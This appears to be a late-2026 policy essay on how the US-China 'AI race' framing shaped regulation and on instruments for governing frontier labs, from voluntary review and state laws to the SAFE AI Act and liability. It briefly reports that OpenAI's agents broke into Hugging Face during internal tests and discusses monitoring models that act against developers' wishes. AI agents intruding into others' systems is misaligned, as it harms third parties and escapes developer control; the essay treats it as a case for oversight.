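At the Shenzhen summit Trump opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day he said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Xi was already asking for more coordination on safety, so joint guardrails would mean that the US had changed its position.

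### How companies helped to frame a race

*When the chips are down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, examines technology companies as power brokers in the US-China "AI race". One of the four sets out much of the argument in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer. American fears date from 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

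Companies have since cited the race with China to argue against regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website warning that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". In March 2025, when the US government asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, from faster building of data centres to looser copyright rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote more mildly of a "global AI competition".

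Anthropic asked for strict controls on chip exports to China and better testing of models for security risks, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. Nvidia, which sells the chips, argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Companies can cite the AI race with China to justify either selling it chips or withholding them, so officials should judge each request on its merits.

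Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that the finished plan appeared that July under the slogan "Winning the Race". It called for removing regulatory barriers and discouraging state AI laws. Several companies had wanted similar policies, but their submissions can't explain the whole plan. Trump had revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day in office, two months before OpenAI and Google wrote to him. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a congressional commission had also recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. Companies may have had more influence through appointments, since several of Trump's AI officials came from technology investment firms or Scale AI.

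The idea of a race also affected the debate in China. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the Action Plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, which Transformer heard second-hand from an American researcher who was there. It is still more direct evidence than anything connecting the labs' speed to a Chinese concession, and it suggests that talk of a race made agreement harder.

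### The order Trump would not sign

On 21 May 2026 Trump cancelled an event where he was due to sign an order on AI oversight. He told reporters that the US was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". In June he signed an order that lets the government vet the most advanced models before release, but only if their developers agree.

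China neither asked for this refusal nor gave anything for it. According to Newsday, plans for the order followed the announcement of Mythos, and Trump turned it down to protect the lead the labs had built. Their progress therefore made the government both more worried about AI and less willing to restrain it. A government that values its lead this much will also want a lot in return for slowing down.

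The labs don't seem to have blocked the order. Several companies had planned to send executives to the signing in May, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the June version. Supporting a voluntary scheme commits a company to little, but in this case the president was less willing to accept oversight than the labs were.

### When a government wants more than a lab does

Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic went to court. In June an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that Trump's new order gave officials enough discretion to "weaponize" it against companies they were clashing with, such as Anthropic.

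The administration also attacked Anthropic's warnings. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of spreading fear to get regulations that suited it. In September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, The New York Times reported that Trump thinks a smart president is all that is needed to rein in AI. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity.

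A lab can be cautious about one decision and take large risks with another. Anthropic was more careful than the government about how the military used its model and, by September, about the pace of development. But it had also built Mythos, and it argues that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states.

The Pentagon's side also has a good argument. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its army uses a tool, and the public can't vote Anthropic's managers out. However, a government can want something its citizens don't. Most Americans tell pollsters they would give up some speed for safety, while the president had put a lead over China first. When the company and the government disagree, an official still has to ask which is closer to what the public that bears the risk wants.

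The dispute also makes it harder for the US to claim that it has no power over the labs. The Pentagon can't stop a training run, but it found a way to punish a lab that refused its demands. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude that Washington is more willing to push its labs to allow wider use of their models than to hold them back.

### How far Beijing controls Chinese labs

DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba and Moonshot are companies too. An essay in The Cairo Review says the developers of China's most advanced models are all civilian and have little or no link to the military, but it argues against US chip controls and may understate those links.

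Beijing can stop a company far more easily than Washington can. In 2020 it halted the share listing of Ant Group, a huge payments company, days before trading was due to begin. Abiri cites research arguing that China also used its crackdown on internet platforms to push large companies towards technologies such as AI. Since 2023, developers of many chatbots have had to pass a security assessment before offering them to the Chinese public. But those rules exempt models a company keeps to itself, so they would not have covered a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Beijing also can't recall an open-weight model once people abroad have downloaded it.

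A government that can stop a lab doesn't necessarily plan to direct it. According to Transformer, China has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state-led effort to build AGI would need. Its main AI strategy aims to spread the technology through industry and doesn't mention AGI. Its latest five-year plan promises only to "explore development paths" towards AGI. Rendall and colleagues likewise think China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

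Chinese companies may be more ambitious than their government. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". If these companies get much closer to recursive self-improvement, Beijing will face the same question as Washington about whether to hold back companies that are giving it an advantage. A promise to restrain them would be easier to believe from Beijing than from Washington, because Beijing has the power to keep it, but foreigners would find it harder to check whether Beijing had done so.

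### Each side's fear as a reason for weaker rules

Each government can cite the other's labs as a reason not to restrain its own. Abiri calls the result "mutually assured deregulation". Suppose the US drops a safety test that delays its labs by a month, and China drops a similar test to keep up. The gap between them stays the same, but both have weaker safeguards, and an accident in either country could hurt the other.

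Abiri argues that giving up safety rules for speed makes sense only if three assumptions hold:

- the lead it buys will last
- the rules really do slow developers down
- the extra speed makes the country safer overall

He rejects all three. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. A gap in test scores doesn't measure how long a country would need to catch up, but the lag of about three months between the best open-weight and closed models supports his point. His argument would be weaker if recursive self-improvement made even a short lead permanent.

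His case against the second assumption is less convincing. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. That may be true of testing and reporting rules. But pacing is meant to slow labs down, for example by making them wait two or three months before using their newest models in research. A government that wants such a rule has to show that the delay would reduce the danger enough to justify it.

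All three assumptions must hold, so a government that doubts any one of them has reason to keep its rules whatever its rival does. If each lab's AI endangers its own country, a safety rule can be worth having even without a treaty.

So far, the evidence of deregulation is clearer in the US than in China. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said was needed to avoid losing to China, but it never became law. China kept its checks on public chatbots. Trump's refusal a year later also shows that leaders can still use the race as an argument against regulation when their country is ahead. Governments can make that argument either to catch up or to protect a lead, so neither position gives them an obvious moment to tighten their rules.

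### Evidence that would show lab pace matters

The clearest evidence would be a Chinese offer that depended on what American labs did, such as a guaranteed supply of rare earths in exchange for a limit on training runs. Weaker evidence would be Chinese negotiators bringing up particular labs, models or incidents. Their American counterparts know whether this happened, and a legislator could ask Bessent about it in a closed hearing.

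Chinese concessions that coincide with lab announcements would be weak evidence that the labs' speed caused them, because labs announce advances so often. If labs announced a major advance in three of every four months, four unrelated concessions would all fall in such months about 32% of the time (0.75^4). A slowdown would be a better test. China should then offer less if the labs' speed had been pressuring Beijing to make concessions, but become more willing to accept limits if that speed had mainly been persuading Beijing that it has to race.

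Anthropic's delay until January happens to overlap with a fourth meeting between Trump and Xi, due in Miami in mid-December, and with the end of the trade truce on 10 January 2027. One company's six-week delay is probably too small to change either government's position. A law that slowed every American lab would be a much better test. If China's offers changed after Congress passed the law but before the labs slowed down, that would suggest Beijing cares whether Washington can control American labs.

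Officials should also look for signs that speed is having the opposite effect. If Beijing began to pool its companies' computing power and cited an American model as the reason in its documents, the labs' pace would have had a large effect without benefiting the US.

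## Choosing how a government can act

The US government can't offer China a slowdown, or give its own citizens one, until it has some power over the labs. As of early December 2026, it depends mostly on their cooperation. Some proposals for changing this would give officials more information about what labs are doing, others would take certain decisions away from labs, and others would make labs pay for more of the harm they cause.

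### Voluntary access and the White House accord

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to ask AI companies for early access to their most advanced models. Agencies get 30 days with a model, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to NOTUS's *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access to Advanced AI*. The order authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a lab can refuse.

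The order mainly helps people who defend computer networks. If a new model is good at finding software flaws, a month's notice lets them fix some of the flaws before attackers can use the model. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that on the day Trump signed it, Anthropic said it would give 150 more organisations access to its unreleased Mythos model for this purpose.

Thirty days is much less useful for detecting a model that might act against its developer's wishes. OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face nearly two months after they first behaved oddly. A review before release would not have covered those agents anyway, because their models were for internal use only.

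The public can't tell whether the reviews are working. The White House finished its framework for testing models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A legislator could ask in a closed hearing how far ahead of each release the lab handed over the model, and whether customers later got the same version. Late deliveries or unfinished versions would show that the arrangement was failing.

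The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also covers what happens during training. Trump signed it on 29 September with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor the model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
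2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and hears from the internal team and the auditors.

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Still, an outside auditor at OpenAI last summer could have asked for a list of every test the company ran with its monitors off.

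The companies have since accepted some deadlines. By 31 December, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

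Governments can easily verify that a company has hired an auditor, but this proves little about the quality of the audits. They will be weak if the company can exclude unreleased models, or if nobody outside the company sees the findings. An official could ask for the auditors' contracts in January, well before any audit is complete.

### Binding rules in US states and Europe

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries give officials some information about the months before a model's release, though the labs write the assessments themselves.

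These laws show that a government can bind the labs without driving them out, since OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco. But the penalties are small. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the state laws cap liability for incidents at between $1 million and $3 million. If labs treat these sums as a running cost, or if states learn of serious incidents from the newspapers, the laws are not working.

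The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that companies put on the European market. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will take more than 10^25 operations to train. It must then assess and reduce the most serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Under the act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, which is 500 times the highest cap under the state laws.

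The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in Europe or have it withdrawn. It can't stop a training run in Texas, and the act may not cover a model that a lab uses only for its own research. If a lab kept its best models out of Europe for months while using them heavily at home, that would suggest the act was changing where companies sell AI more than how they build it.

### Audits by private bodies

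Governments could leave much of the checking of AI developers to private specialists. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that met a body's heightened standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers misusing their models.

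Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly and that competing bodies could try different methods. He also recommends regulating the company instead of each model. Companies update their models almost weekly, and a threshold based on one training method may miss models made with another. Certifying the whole company would also cover models for internal use, which would help with cases like the Hugging Face break-in.

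The certifiers might also compete for business by being lenient. Ball includes safeguards against this, but the developer still chooses its certifier and can leave the scheme. If labs moved towards the certifiers that failed the fewest applicants, or if certified labs had as many incidents as others, the government should withdraw its authorisation. The legal protection would not cover a lab whose own agents broke into another company, since that would not involve misuse by a customer.

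Congress has considered a compulsory version. The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June, would have required large developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", Cybersecurity Dive reported. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, would have certified these organisations. The draft would also have overridden many state AI laws, and Bullock (2026) argued in *Congress Should Do Something* that overriding them made an otherwise good bill worse than no bill.

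### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI as of 4 December. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for testing advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, although a September Senate draft would have, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

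The FRONTIER Act requires the least of the labs. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online essay, describes the July version, which required transparency and incident reports from any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It also required large developers to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version still contains no binding federal safety standards.

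A bill requiring audits of AI labs could give officials a great deal of information, and legislators would not have to decide in advance how safe a model must be. But an auditor might find that a lab was taking a large risk without breaking any rule. If auditors reported the same unsolved problem year after year, that would suggest that information alone was not enough.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with private verifiers doing the testing. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, labs already treat the administration's voluntary review much like a licence.

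Approval puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the evidence. It also holds every lab to the same requirement, so a careful lab loses less by testing thoroughly. But a licence to release doesn't cover the months when a lab uses a model internally. The bill could encourage labs to keep their strongest models to themselves. A growing gap between the models labs use and those they sell would show that this was happening.

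The SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving the government a say over the pace of AI development. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, released a draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

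CAISI could also make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources they use to develop models, such as computing power. It could also require a certain amount of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. This is the power most relevant to recursive self-improvement.

The bill's main weakness is that most of it would take 18 months to come into effect, although emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost at once. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the delayed parts would start in September 2028, two years after Paul Christiano published his estimates of the risk of a catastrophic loss of control. Those estimates put the risk at 15% over three years, and imply almost 10% over the first two if the risk is the same in the second and third years.

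The bill could also fail after taking effect if CAISI set limits so high that no lab ever reached them. Officials would see this in the evaluators' records, because no lab would have changed a training plan in response to a limit.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but the White House may be unreceptive, according to Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so Republican support will still matter.

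### Amodei's principles and Anthropic's draft bill

Amodei's five principles for legislation overlap with the SAFE AI Act on testing, embedded evaluators and limits on recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that federal law should mostly set minimum standards that states can add to, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits.

His proposal that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for their research would be easier to enforce than a limit on capabilities. An inspector needs two dates and a record of what the model did between them, whereas nobody has agreed how to measure capabilities for a legal limit. But if companies update their models almost weekly, the law must define which changes count as a new model. Otherwise, a lab could call each large improvement an update and never have to wait.

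Six weeks before the essay, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. Companies often ask for less in a bill than in an essay because they want the bill to pass. Anthropic may also have changed its mind between the two. Legislators can find out by asking the company to support specific clauses of the SAFE AI Act, including those that would slow Anthropic.

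### Public ownership and a state-run project

A government that owned a lab could make the decisions itself. None of the three bills would create government ownership, but the US has recently bought stakes in technology companies. In 2025 it took about 10% of the chip maker Intel, without a seat on the board.

Buying control of a frontier lab would be much harder. At Anthropic, for example, the founders' company holds a majority of the votes on most matters. A government that bought every other share would still be outvoted, so it would probably need a law that let it take over the company and compensate the owners.

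A state could also build its own lab, which would have no shareholders to satisfy and could choose to be cautious. In the race models, its caution could make private firms more cautious too, but an extra competitor also adds danger.

The case for public ownership depends heavily on what the government wants. The British test in July showed that officials can misjudge a model even when they have no product to sell. A US administration that cared most about beating China might push a public lab to move faster than its private owners had, and it would then have to regulate itself. Warning signs would include safety staff who could not report to the legislature and managers whose main goal was to match or beat a rival country's progress.

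### Making the lab pay more

The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would help a victim such as Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI covering the tests that led to the break-in. Amodei prefers a rule that holds companies responsible when they fail to take reasonable care. Neither rule does much to prevent disasters large enough to bankrupt the lab that causes them.

A government can fine a lab before anyone gets hurt. The Great American AI Act would have allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A lab that broke one rule to avoid a six-week delay would owe at most $42 million, which is trivial for a leading lab. A fine set as a share of revenue, as in Europe, is more likely to change a lab's decision.

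Liability rules are failing if labs budget for the payments and continue as before, or if victims settle in secret and nobody learns what went wrong. A legislature could set lower penalties for labs that report incidents early, so that they are less afraid to search their own records for them.

### One training run under every option

A hypothetical case shows how differently these instruments work. Suppose a lab plans a training run for which AI will do most of the research. The run starts on 1 March 2027 and ends on 1 June. That day, the lab starts using the finished model to develop its successor. It plans to release the finished model on 1 October. Assume also that each bill becomes law on 1 March, which is a favourable assumption for the bills.

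| Instrument | What an official could learn | What an official could delay or forbid | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | What the finished model can do, if the lab shares it | Nothing | About 1 September |
| White House accord | Whatever the lab or its auditor passes on | Nothing | Auditor due before the run |
| State laws | The lab's framework and serious incidents; in California, summaries of internal risk assessments | Nothing, but a breach can lead to a fine | Already in force in California |
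| EU AI Act | That the run will pass the threshold, if the model is for sale in Europe | Sale in Europe | Within two weeks of the lab knowing |
| Private certification | What the certifier reports | Nothing, but the lab could lose its legal protection | Once certifiers exist |
| FRONTIER Act | Audit findings and incidents | A model found to be dangerous | Once the regulator is ready |
| MONITOR Act | Verifiers' test results | Release on 1 October | Once the regulator is ready |
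| SAFE AI Act, emergency powers | Little by themselves | A model that poses a serious and immediate danger | Almost at once |
| SAFE AI Act, other powers | What evaluators see inside the lab | Internal use, release, and research without enough human oversight | 1 September 2028 |
| Amodei's wait, as law | When the lab finished the model and began using it | Research use until 31 July to 30 August | As soon as the law says |
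| Public ownership | Everything the lab knows | Any part of the plan | After a law and a takeover |

US officials currently have no legal power to stop the run. Even the 90-day review in the earlier draft of Trump's order would have begun on 3 July, a month after the model started work on its successor.

The emergency powers take effect soon enough but fit the case badly. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), they are for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". A training run that might lead to a dangerous model next year would probably not qualify. Similarly, another bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model only in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*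 (2026).

An official who wanted to act before 1 March would first need to know about the run. According to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how far AI systems research and develop their successors. That would reveal a trend, though not necessarily one company's plan. Without a new law, federal agencies could also ask for notice of such runs in their contracts with the labs. A lab that wanted government business might accept, but it could also decline the contract.

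Legislators could shorten the 18 months for the simplest rules. Requiring labs to give notice of a large training run, then wait a fixed period before using the model in research, doesn't depend on a new safety test. The AI Futures Project estimates that the wait Amodei proposes would gain only about two months, but officials could apply it while they worked out the harder standards.

### When the government is part of the problem

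A government may want to take more risk than a lab does. Trump turned down oversight in May to protect America's lead, and the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing some military uses. Giving such a government more power over a lab could make the lab less safe.

The best protection is a law that lets the government slow a lab but not order it to go faster. Congress can also set some limits itself, such as a fixed waiting period, instead of leaving them all to a commerce secretary who works for the president. State laws and private lawsuits would continue if the federal government lost interest. None of this would stop a determined president from ignoring a risk, but the lab would have more legal grounds for refusing to go along.

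Companies may also capture their regulator, getting it to serve their interests. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Politico, quoted by Semafor, called the cut in the review period from 90 days to 30 the AI industry's "latest victory" in its effort to avoid heavier oversight. These facts don't prove that the money bought the shorter review. NOTUS reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had worried about the effect on the industry, and he may simply have persuaded the president.

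Capture is a reason to design a regulator carefully, but a poor argument for self-policing, under which companies write and enforce all the rules. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups asked Congress for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. State powers are a useful safeguard against capture because a company would have to win over several governments instead of one. Publishing audit findings would also make it easier to spot a regulator favouring a company.

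The objection that governments lack expertise is harder to answer. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules and found that its most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, relied on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". A regulator could approve a dangerous model because it passed a bad test, and the approval might make everyone less careful.

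A government that lacks technical expertise can start with rules that need little technical judgement, such as access, incident reports and waiting periods. Working inside labs would help evaluators write better tests. The 18-month delay in the SAFE AI Act could also build expertise if the government used it to hire people and develop standards. But the labs pay very well, and a regulator that can't keep its staff will depend on the companies to explain their own models.

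### Moving abroad and competition law

Strict rules might drive development to other countries. A company can register a subsidiary abroad in a few days, but moving a frontier lab means finding enormous data centres, power and staff. Most of the computing power is in the US, and the US government controls exports of the best chips. It can also apply its rules to any model sold to Americans, wherever the developer trained it. Amodei wants the US to keep its export controls while it seeks cooperation with China on safety.

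This reply is strongest for rules that delay a lab by weeks. A delay of several years would give other countries time to build data centres and investors a reason to fund them. Legislators can track where labs place their largest training runs and where their senior researchers move. A new data centre for frontier training in another country would be a serious warning, while a small office there would be weak evidence that a lab is relocating.

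Labs could agree to slow down without waiting for a law, but competition law might prevent them. When rivals agree to limit what they produce, customers usually pay more and get less. Three labs that agreed to train smaller models might be protecting the public or saving money at their customers' expense. Ball points out that even sharing technical safety information directly could breach antitrust law, and suggests that a government or private body pass it between labs.

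In July, Sen. Adam Schiff and three other members of Congress proposed a partial solution, a bill that would let AI developers share information about security threats and coordinate their responses, with protections against anti-competitive behaviour (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). An agreement to slow AI development in general would go well beyond the bill's purpose.

A speed limit set by law would largely avoid the problem, because the labs would be obeying the government and would not have to agree with each other. Congress could instead allow a narrow exemption for joint limits that a regulator had approved, with an end date and a ban on discussing prices. If the labs then raised prices but did no more safety work, the regulator should end the exemption.
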